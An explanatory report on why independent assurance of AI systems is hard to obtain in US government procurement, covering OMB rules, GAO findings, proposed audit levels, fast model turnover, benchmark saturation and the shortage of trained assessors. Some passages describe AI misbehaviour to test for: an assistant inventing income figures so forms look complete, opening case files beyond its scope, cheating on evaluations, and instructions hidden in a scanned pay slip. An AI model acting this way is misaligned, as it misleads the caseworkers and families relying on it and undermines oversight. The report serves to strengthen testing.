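# Obstacles to independent assurance of AI systems in government procurement and deployment

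## What independent assurance is and how governments buy AI

Independent assurance of an AI system, also called third-party assurance, is evidence and argument, gathered by a stated method, that the system meets a stated claim well enough for someone to rely on it. It is independent if whoever gathers the evidence neither supplies the system nor depends on its sale. US agencies already use AI to assess veterans' benefit claims, match faces at airport checkpoints and pick out possible military targets in imagery, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Independent assurance is useful to governments because private companies build most of this technology, and an agency can seldom inspect the inner workings of a commercial product to check the seller's description for itself.

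Independent assurance is hard to get because developers change their models faster than anyone can assess them, few people are trained to assess them, and tests of whether a system will behave as intended are too immature to support firm conclusions.

### From claim to conclusion

Suppose a benefits agency wants a document assistant, which is software built on a large language model that reads scanned application forms and fills in income, household size and dates for a caseworker to check. The vendor says it is accurate. Nobody can test that until someone makes the claim specific, for instance that the assistant gets every field right on at least 98 percent of the forms this agency receives. An assessor (the person or firm doing the assurance work) then draws 2,000 old forms that the vendor has never seen, has caseworkers work out the right answers by hand, and compares the assistant's answers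 with theirs. The assistant makes at least one mistake on 30 forms, or 1.5 percent.

Drawing a conclusion from that number requires an argument, which is easy to skip. Sampling error alone leaves the true error rate between about 1.0 and 2.1 percent, so the claim looks likely but isn't settled. The conclusion also depends on the old forms resembling next year's, and on the agency installing the same version the assessor tested, with the same settings. Somebody also has to decide whether a wrong income figure, which could cost a family its payments, counts the same as a wrong date. An honest conclusion will be narrower than the sales pitch: this version, with these settings, probably met the target on last year's typed forms, and nobody tested handwritten ones. An official who uses the assistant on handwritten forms has no assurance for that use.

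### Who does the assessing, and what they produce

The vendor, the agency, or an outsider could run that test. The vendor knows the product best but has the strongest interest in a favorable result. The agency knows its own forms and has no stake in the vendor's revenue, but the office that pushed for the purchase usually wants the system deployed, and the agency sees only what the vendor lets it see. An outside assessor has neither interest, at least in principle, but also needs the vendor's cooperation to get access.

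The terms "evaluation" and "audit" are often confused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with 48 authors, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization running it. The run on 2,000 forms is an evaluation. An audit is broader. It is a systematic examination of an organization's records, technology and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. An auditor of the document assistant might repeat a sample of the vendor's own tests, read its incident log, check that caseworkers review the output, and sign a written conclusion.

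Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent to assess or certify others. Without it, a buyer has little way to tell whether a certificate is reliable. For the most advanced AI, accreditation was still a recommendation in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation program for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

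### What exactly is under test

A model is the trained network, while a system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data and safeguards, as the agency uses it. The difference matters because a vendor can change what the product does without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues list the settings that can do this: the standing instructions, the input and output filters, the databases from which the system retrieves information, the tools it can operate, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. They also warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that chains many tool calls together. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when the model itself is worrying.

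For the benefits agency, the developer's published test results for the underlying model are therefore a starting point at best. An assistant that only reads forms may need quite different assurance from one that can also write to the case database, even if both use the same model.

A second distinction is between what a system can do and what it tends to do. A capability test measures how well a system performs when it tries, such as whether the assistant can read a smudged pay slip. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within its authorized scope. An alignment test examines the system's tendencies, especially where it could deceive, cheat or exceed its authority. For example, testers might check whether the assistant invents an income figure when the pay slip is missing so that the form looks complete, or whether it opens other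 case files when it has access to all of them but needs only one. An assistant could score perfectly on the 2,000 forms and still do either.

### The proposed levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favorable verdict after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors verified and how much they took on trust. The audits examine developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The table summarizes the levels. In it, "API access" means the remote connection through which customers normally use a model.

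| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors get | What a reader may conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements by the company | Standard tests turned up no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the paperwork; anything the company hides |
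| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas nobody sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process | The findings are very likely true, and no large training run went undisclosed | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware supply chain |
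| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has been trying to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The biggest practical step is from AAL-1, where auditors largely accept the company's statements, to AAL-2, where they reproduce a sample of its tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected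 AAL-2 to become workable in early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

All of this is a proposal that no government has to follow. Its cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty", and several people who wrote it work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR. The scheme also assumes accredited auditors from AAL-2 upward, but there is no program to accredit them.

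The scheme also leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate someone else's model without significantly extending what it can do, which presumably includes many government contractors. If the benefits agency's vendor is one of them, an AAL-2 audit of the model's developer would be useful background, but somebody would still have to test the document assistant. Brundage and colleagues accept this and say that audits of developers need to be combined with assessments of particular deployments. Developer audits are still attractive to governments because many agencies could share one, whereas today each agency would have to investigate the developer on its own.

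### Where assurance can enter the buying cycle

GAO divides federal contracting into three phases: before award, award and after award. The main rules for AI in all three come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies. Its director issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-22 (Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025)). The White House (2025) announced the memorandum together with M-25-21, a companion on the use of AI. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, presented both as fixes for bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The testing rules are therefore part of a policy whose main purpose was to speed up adoption.

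Before awarding a contract, officials define what they need, research the market and write the solicitation, the document that invites offers. Vought tells agencies to assemble a team with mixed expertise and to judge early whether the system is likely to serve "high-impact" uses, in which its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or safety effects on people. A benefits decision would clearly qualify if the assistant's output largely settled it. Where practicable, agencies should also seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. Assurance is easiest to bring in at this stage, because the agency can still write its need as a testable claim and ask bidders for any third-party reports they already hold.

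At the award stage, officials compare offers, negotiate and choose a vendor. M-25-22 states that agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable" test proposed solutions during this stage. GAO's summary of the memorandum lists this testing among the things agencies are encouraged to do. The original wording is stronger, though "practicable" still gives a hurried office wide discretion over how much to test.

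The contract itself has to let the agency keep testing after award, for example every quarter or twice a year. Vought adds some sensible detail about how:

- For independent evaluations, agencies must use data that they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to those data, which should resemble the data in actual use as closely as possible.
- Vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete the evaluation.
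- An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then watch closely and demand results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable.
- The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and must not stop the agency from disclosing the methods or results internally.

The rule about hidden data is needed because a vendor that has seen the 2,000 forms can tune the assistant until it passes on them. The score is then weak evidence of how well the assistant will handle the next 2,000.

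In this memorandum, "independent evaluation" means that the agency evaluates the system itself, without relying on the vendor. The memorandum does not require an agency to hire a third party. An agency with good data scientists could do well under these rules, but one without them may be unable to use its right to test.

After awarding a contract, the agency installs the system, oversees it and eventually renews or closes the contract. Before deployment, an AI system that runs as a federal information system needs an authorization to operate, in which an official formally accepts its risks. Information-security law imposes this requirement, so the authorization file does not automatically include an assessor's findings on problems such as invented income figures. The agency can also consider new evidence later, during periodic evaluations, when a new version arrives and when it decides whether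 to renew.

M-25-22 also has considerable gaps in coverage. It applies to solicitations issued and renewal options exercised from the end of September 2025. It does not cover intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, or common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

OMB has since added rules for large language models. *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (Federal News Network, 2025) reports that a memorandum of December 11, 2025 requires agencies to obtain information from vendors to check that a model meets principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. One of those principles is that a model should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. This is harder to test because it concerns what a model tends to do. Agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights,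 the numbers that make up a trained network, according to *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026). That is in tension with AAL-3, which needs full access to the model, although an auditor could inspect the model in confidence without the vendor disclosing the weights to the agency.

The rules were still changing in October 2026. AI-specific contract language from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, had an effective date of October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued guidance on October 23 for carrying out the truth-seeking and neutrality directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

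### The main procurement vehicles

A procurement vehicle is the type of contract or agreement an agency uses to make a purchase. The choice of vehicle largely determines who writes the testing terms and when.

Most ordinary purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general rulebook for contracts. GAO describes several ready-made ways to buy under it. The Federal Supply Schedule is a GSA catalog of preapproved vendors and set prices. An indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity contract lets agencies place orders when they don't know in advance how much they will need or when. A blanket purchase agreement fixes terms and prices for repeat purchases. GSA's OneGov strategy, which began in April 2025, applies the same approach across the whole government, and by August of that year GSA had reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All of these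 save time because someone has already negotiated the terms. If those terms include access for assessors, every agency that orders gets it, but an agency placing a single order is in a weak position to add access that was left out. OMB told agencies in July 2025 to consolidate more of their purchasing through GSA, so the terms GSA negotiates will probably become more important.

An agency with unusual needs can award a new contract. It may pay a fixed price if it can define its requirements well, or reimburse the vendor's costs if it can't. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a custom contract for a tool to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. A new contract gives the agency the most freedom to require its own tests, but it makes the purchase slower.

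Other transaction agreements fall largely outside the FAR. In July 2025 the Department of Defense used them with four leading AI companies, with ceilings of $200 million. These agreements attract firms that dislike government contracting rules, but they don't always include the FAR's default protections, so assessors may have no right of access unless an official adds one. GAO had warned earlier that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

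Sometimes an agency does not set out to buy AI. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor also offered a chatbot that the requirements had not called for. In a purchase like this, an assessor has no claim to test, because nobody has written down what the chatbot is supposed to do.

### What GAO examined

The same GAO report is the fullest official account of how these purchases work in practice. Between October 2024 and April 2026, the auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at VA and two at GSA. They analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from those acquisitions and interviewed officials at the four agencies and at the Department of Commerce. They chose the cases for variety and state that findings from the sample cannot be generalized to the rest of government.

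From the interviews GAO kept the difficulties that a majority of the five agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas, and then confirmed that all five agencies faced each one:

- access to subject matter experts
- protection of government data and intellectual property rights
- traditional acquisition time frames and contract approaches
- definition of requirements and contract terms
- early testing and continuous evaluation
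- AI pricing and overall cost

Problems with time frames, experts and testing correspond closely to the three obstacles to independent assurance. VA leaders described contracts that take two years to award, and all five agencies lacked data scientists and engineers. Officials at the government's standards institute said that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist. Contract terms also matter because they determine what anyone may test.

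The list records what officials found hard, but it does not rank the six areas or measure how often each one spoiled a purchase. GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI buying was relatively mature. Less experienced agencies probably don't find it easier, but that can't be confirmed from the report. A bigger limit is that agencies awarded all 44 contracts and agreements between September 2018 and February 2025, before M-25-22 existed, so the sample shows the problems the memorandum was supposed to address but not whether it has helped.

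## Why assurance results go out of date

The benefits agency's test on 2,000 forms covered one version of the document assistant, with one set of settings, on one year's forms. Any of these can change during the contract. A material change is one large enough that earlier assurance results may no longer hold. The most advanced systems can undergo material changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

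An assurance result can go out of date in four ways. The vendor may replace the model. The system may gain new tools, instructions or data while the model stays the same. New abilities may create risks that the old tests did not cover. And the tests may become too easy to distinguish one system from another. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another. For example, keeping an old version prevents the vendor from replacing the model, but it doesn't help with a test that every system passes.

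### The vendor replaces the model

Suppose the vendor moves the document assistant to a newer model that is better on average. The agency's 1.5 percent error rate was measured on the old model. The new one may read smudged pay slips more accurately but guess more often when a slip is missing, and nobody will know until someone runs the forms again.

Developers release new models often. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leader changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

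How often the lead changes is an imperfect measure of how quickly assurance results go out of date. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and says that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the leads. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps between leaders have also become smaller. More importantly, an agency that uses an Anthropic model has no reason to retest it when OpenAI takes the lead. It needs to know how often its own vendor releases a new model. The release dates in Epoch AI's data show six versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between May 22, 2025 and May 28, 2026, with an average gap of 74 days and a most recent gap of 42. Agencies probably change models less often than this, because customers don't have to switch on release day.

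The pace had not eased by the autumn of 2026, when Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. In the newsletter *AI #192*, thezvi wrote that this "largely invalidates" his review of Argon and its safety documentation. Customers could not use Carbon yet, and a blog review takes much less time to redo than an audit. Still, an agency that had just begun testing Argon would have had to choose between finishing work on a model about to be superseded and waiting for Carbon.

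Governments buy much more slowly than AI developers release new versions. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award, partly because approval can take up to a year, and that agencies buying at this pace are no longer purchasing innovation. At the recent rate of Claude Opus releases, two years would bring about ten versions. Two years isn't an average, but even a six-month purchase would span two new versions. A demonstration early in the process may therefore reveal little about the product the agency eventually installs.

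Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, an AI infrastructure program, told GAO that the traditional approach, in which five years of development precede operations and maintenance, doesn't reflect the realities of AI. Under that approach, a system is expected to be more or less finished on delivery, so testers can examine it once, at the end of development, but there is no such end point for a system whose model changes every few months.

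A quicker purchase can make later testing harder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help local communities write plans for reducing disaster risk. Officials used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long to meet key deadlines, but this limited the AI terms they could add. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to do any testing after award to improve the planning features.

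### The system changes around the same model

An agency can easily miss a change to the rest of the system because the model's name stays the same. Suppose the vendor lets the document assistant write directly to the case database to save caseworkers typing. The assistant still makes mistakes on 1.5 percent of forms, but now a wrong income figure reaches a family's record before anyone checks it. Or suppose caseworkers complain about blank fields, and the vendor adds a standing instruction to complete every field. The same model may then start making up figures. The agency could also cause the change itself by redesigning its form.

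Commercial developers continually update their AI and fine-tune it (train it further) for particular uses, according to GAO. Most of the contracts and agreements GAO studied in depth were for services, and most of the licenses covered software that the vendor runs and the agency uses on demand. A vendor can change such software without the agency installing anything. GAO also warns of "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time. This can happen even if nobody changes the software, for instance when a model reads pay slips and employers adopt a new layout.

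Vendors may not announce such changes, so it is hard to say how often they invalidate a result. But an agency that tracks only the model's version number will miss all of them.

### New abilities create risks that the old tests missed

Sometimes the old result is still correct but is no longer enough. If the assistant's original model could only read text, the assessor had no reason to check whether it would open other families' files, but that is one of the first things to check if a later model can operate software. A high score on a rerun of the 2,000 forms would not show whether the assistant opens those files.

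METR tracks the growth of AI abilities by time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. If that continued through a two-year purchase, the horizon would double six times, to 64 times its starting length. A list of risks that officials drew up at the start could be badly incomplete by the end.

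That multiplication probably overstates what most agencies would notice. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where success is clearly defined. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Rapid progress in programming is therefore weak evidence of how soon an AI system that reads forms could operate a case-management system through its screens.

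This problem is larger for anyone who assesses a whole developer. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its report on November 5, 2026. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so at least one, and probably two, finished during METR's investigation. METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

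The title of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sensibly ties the conclusions to a single month. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge which conclusions would still hold for the next model.

### The tests stop telling systems apart

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. This tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. Expert-curated benchmarks lasted better, but keeping the test data private made no difference. OMB's rule that vendors should not see an agency's test data still makes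 sense, but secrecy can't stop systems from improving enough to pass without having seen the data.

Whether saturation matters depends on the claim. A near-perfect score supports a claim that the assistant gets 98 percent of forms right. But an agency may need to know the limit of what a system can do, for instance to rule out that it could break into other systems. A near-perfect score shows only that this limit is above what the test can measure.

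When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problem set in between.

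Tests can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training. Other benchmarks have flaws too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch, in its latest benchmark reviews, had verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four. An official who compares vendors by their published scores could easily be relying on a faulty test.

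METR has also run out of difficult tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it, and finding where the curve crosses 50 percent. Locating that point requires a sufficient number of tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May this was no longer enough, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

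Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for these errors might cut the 50 percent horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

METR says each of these evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. Staff set up access to the model, adjust its tools on a small practice set, launch about 1,000 runs, fix whatever breaks, and review suspicious successes by hand in case the model cheated. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. After its May update, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all released in April, still had no published time horizon.

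In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to build because METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it. AI can't take over the design work yet. One of the new tasks was to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

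### Ways to keep results current

The simplest remedy is for the agency to keep using the version of the model and the settings that the assessor examined, so that the result still describes the system in use. If the vendor hosts the model, this works only while the vendor keeps that version running, which depends on contract terms about notice of changes and overlap between versions. The agency has firmer control over an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the trained network and the agency can keep its own copy.

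An agency that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model gives up little capability at first. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, although Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A gap of that size would hardly affect a system that reads forms. But a frozen model falls further behind every month, and the agency has to run and secure its copy. Freezing the model also doesn't prevent errors on new pay-slip layouts or stop attackers from finding new ways to trick it.

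An agency that accepts updates can reassess only the claims each update affects, provided somebody has worked out which parts of the system each claim depends on. If the vendor adds write access to the case database, the assessor should test what the assistant writes and when, but doesn't need to retest how well it reads typed forms. If the vendor replaces the model, nearly every result is in doubt, and the assessor should rerun the 2,000 forms. This takes fairly little work because caseworkers have already determined the right answers.

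Judging what a change could affect takes the most work. It depends on the vendor describing the change accurately, and parts that are safe on their own can still interact badly. A mistake in this judgment is worse than an ordinary gap in testing, because the agency will believe that the old result still applies.

GSA already does some regular retesting for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several generative AI models. Officials told GAO that they run leading models through a battery of performance tests and track the results over time. They use the results to decide whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. One office can do this work for many agencies. But general tests can't measure how well a model reads a particular agency's forms, and a model can perform well on them and still have bad tendencies.

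Continuous monitoring checks the system while it is in use. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change:

- Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A training run, a new release or an incident would trigger its own review.
- Automated tools would continuously watch the things that change fastest, such as the model's responses, its configuration and how people use it.

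Even the document assistant is hard to monitor. Suppose caseworkers recheck a random 200 forms each week. At the old error rate of 1.5 percent they should find about three bad forms, and if the rate doubles they should find about six. If the agency investigates whenever they find six or more, it will raise a false alarm about one week in twelve, and in any given week it will catch a doubled error rate only a little more than half the time. Pooling four weeks of results would make the difference much clearer, but by then the agency will have processed a month of forms at the higher rate. A larger weekly sample would reveal the change sooner but take more of the caseworkers' time, which the assistant was supposed to save.

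Assurance can also lapse when a specified event occurs. In the "live certification" that Brundage and colleagues describe, a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. After a material change, the certificate loses its status or drops to a lower level until someone has reviewed the change. Aviation and information security provide precedents. An aviation organization that no longer meets the requirements because its activities have changed must seek an amendment to its approval, and an organization certified for information security must maintain its controls continuously.

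AI systems may change far more often than aircraft operators do, and there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. Requiring a review after very small changes would leave the certificate lapsed most of the time, but setting the threshold too high would miss important changes. An agency could partly avoid this problem by choosing triggers that fit its own use, such as a new model, a new tool, a new data source, a redesigned form, or an error rate above 2 percent.

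The agency would also have to decide in advance what happens when the assurance lapses. If caseworkers have come to depend on the AI assistant, switching it off delays families' payments, so managers will be tempted to keep using it without assurance. A fallback such as full manual checking makes the agency more likely to switch it off, but the agency has to keep enough staff to do the checking.

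### Whether narrow uses are exempt

Most of the evidence about the speed of change comes from competition among the most advanced models, which is far removed from many government uses. The document assistant will do the same job next year as this year, so it is reasonable to ask why this year's assurance result would not still apply.

Some evidence supports this view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is far less capable in real work than benchmarks suggest. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that its AI completes with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Epoch got a similar result when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work to see whether they could automate it, which Mantell and Stewart summarize as "not yet". METR itself sees little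 reason to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

Naam's argument is a good reason not to panic about every release, but he is a commentator who relies largely on data from two companies. He is also writing about how fast AI is improving, while an agency that wants to reuse an old result needs to know whether the new version behaves like the old one on the agency's own forms. A new version could make different mistakes even if it is no better overall.

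The objection is strongest against saturation and new abilities. A test that is too easy for the best models is still useful to the agency if it catches an assistant that misreads forms. New abilities matter less if the assistant has no tools for using them, though someone has to confirm this after each update. The objection is weaker when the vendor replaces the model, because the agency has to run the test again, even though it can reuse the forms, the answers and the 98 percent target. It is weakest when the system changes, because that is how a narrow use becomes a broad one, for example when an assistant that only read forms gains the ability to write to the case database.

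A narrow use can also have high stakes. VA's tool for finding signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers, which it retired in January 2023, had one task, but even a small rise in missed cases could have been serious. Officials should want a tool like that retested after any change of model, even if its task stays the same.

The objection is weakest for general-purpose chatbots, such as those available through USAi. An employee might use one to draft a letter and then to summarize a medical file, so there is no fixed set of forms to rerun. An official who wants assurance for the medical summaries has to treat them as a separate use, write down what counts as a good summary, and find someone competent to test the summaries against that standard.

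## The shortage of trained assessors

Few people can assess a government AI system competently on their own, because the work combines skills that usually belong to separate careers. To assess the document assistant, which reads benefit applications, somebody would need:

- machine learning, to know that an instruction to complete every field may lead the model to make up figures, and to design a test that catches this
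- statistics, to draw a fair sample of forms and work out how strongly 30 bad forms out of 2,000 support the 98 percent target
- security, to check whether an applicant could hide instructions to the model in a scanned pay slip
- law, to turn rules on privacy and benefit decisions into something a tester can measure
- knowledge of the benefits service, to recognize which mistakes cost families money and which applicants fill in the form in unusual ways

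A report can look complete even if its team lacked one of these skills. A statistician who has never worked in a benefits office could correctly report an error rate of 1.5 percent without noticing that most of the errors were on forms from self-employed applicants, whose income changes from month to month.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. The interviewees named three core areas of knowledge: technical skills, law and policy, and risk management. They thought it unlikely that anyone would have deep expertise in all three, and they preferred a team of specialists to generalists. The sample is small, and people who sell assurance have some interest in describing it as difficult. But accountants,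 who have long audited other things, take the same view. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, describes the necessary skills as "not naturally present in one person".

A team of specialists is expensive, and its members have to understand one another. A lawyer may know what makes a benefit decision unlawful without knowing what a test can measure, and a data scientist may have the opposite problem. Groves and colleagues warn that assurance companies may come under pressure to hire more people than they can support. A small firm with one specialist in each field can take on only one full assessment at a time, and has to stop work if its security expert leaves.

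Experience assessing one kind of AI also transfers poorly to another. Methods for assessing older systems that predict or classify, such as credit-scoring models, are fairly well established, but methods for systems that generate text have lagged behind the technology. One interviewee estimated that evaluation practices for AI agents, which take actions on their own, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. That is one person's guess, but if it is even roughly right, an agency can't assume that a good assessor of chatbots will be good at assessing agents.

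New assessors have no obvious way into the field. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) drew on research with the Alan Turing Institute into the skills that AI auditors need. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and teach little of practical use. This probably limits how fast the workforce can grow, since the experienced staff who do the training are also needed to carry out assessments.

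### Outside assessors and officials

Governments are short of outside assessors, who run the tests and sign the conclusion. Governments are also short of officials who can decide what needs testing, choose an assessor and understand the report. Hiring more outside assessors doesn't solve the shortage of officials.

For example, the benefits agency might hire an excellent firm to measure the assistant's accuracy only on typed forms, because nobody at the agency realized that a third of applicants write by hand. The agency would then use the assistant on handwritten forms without any evidence of its accuracy on them. An agency with good data scientists of its own would be less likely to make this mistake.

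### How many outside assessors there are

The UK has counted its assurance industry more carefully than most countries have. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly the value of their output minus the cost of the materials and services they buy in). The government's September 2025 roadmap used the same estimates.

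These figures overstate the supply of independent assessors. Of the 524 firms, 225 (43 percent) are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, 84 (16 percent) are specialized assurance companies and 33 are organizations that mainly use AI in-house. Many of these businesses sell advice, training or software tools, so much of their staff may never test a customer's system and sign a conclusion about it. The UK government says third-party assurance firms make up "a relatively small portion" of the market, but gives no number.

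According to DSIT, specialized firms and AI developers employ 96 percent of the assurance workforce. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two or three each. The specialized firms are mostly very small or medium-sized, although they produce more than a third of the industry's value. The count excludes nonprofits and universities because they don't sell commercial services, so it leaves out some capable assessors.

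The supply of assessors is growing. A UK government study in 2023 found 17 specialized companies, and another study about a year later found 84. Some of that increase could come from different search methods, but the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also found signs of growth at 80 percent of the specialized firms. It estimated that the UK market is larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the US, Germany and France. If so, the US government has a proportionally smaller industry to draw on than the UK government does.

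It is less clear whether a lack of assessors is holding this market back. DSIT found that both supply and demand were below their potential. Only 44 percent of the business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing regulations, and only 35 percent had heard of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies that don't know what assurance is won't buy much of it, and without that demand, assurance firms have little reason to train more assessors.

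There is still good reason to believe the shortage is real. Assurance firms, especially smaller ones, told the UK government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. Employers often say this when the real problem is the salary they offer, so their statements alone aren't strong evidence. But there is also no normal route into the job, which is an independent reason to expect too few candidates. A count of vacancies or of assessments that firms turned down would be much better evidence, but nobody has published one.

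### The UK's plan to build a profession

Even when an agency finds an assessor, it may not be able to tell whether the assessor is competent. Several organizations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, train and certify AI auditors. But the UK government found it difficult to establish the quality of existing certificates, and none of them came from an organization accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks certifiers. One person working in the field told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart.

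The government considered three ways to make quality easier to recognize.

| Model | Who or what gets the credential | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalization | An individual assessor, through certification or registration | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and newcomers get a recognized route into the job | It relies on courses and qualifications that are still patchy |
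| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Customers get more consistent work from different firms | It is slow and costly, and may imply agreement on methods where there is none |
| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Buyers can look up firms that an official body has checked | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

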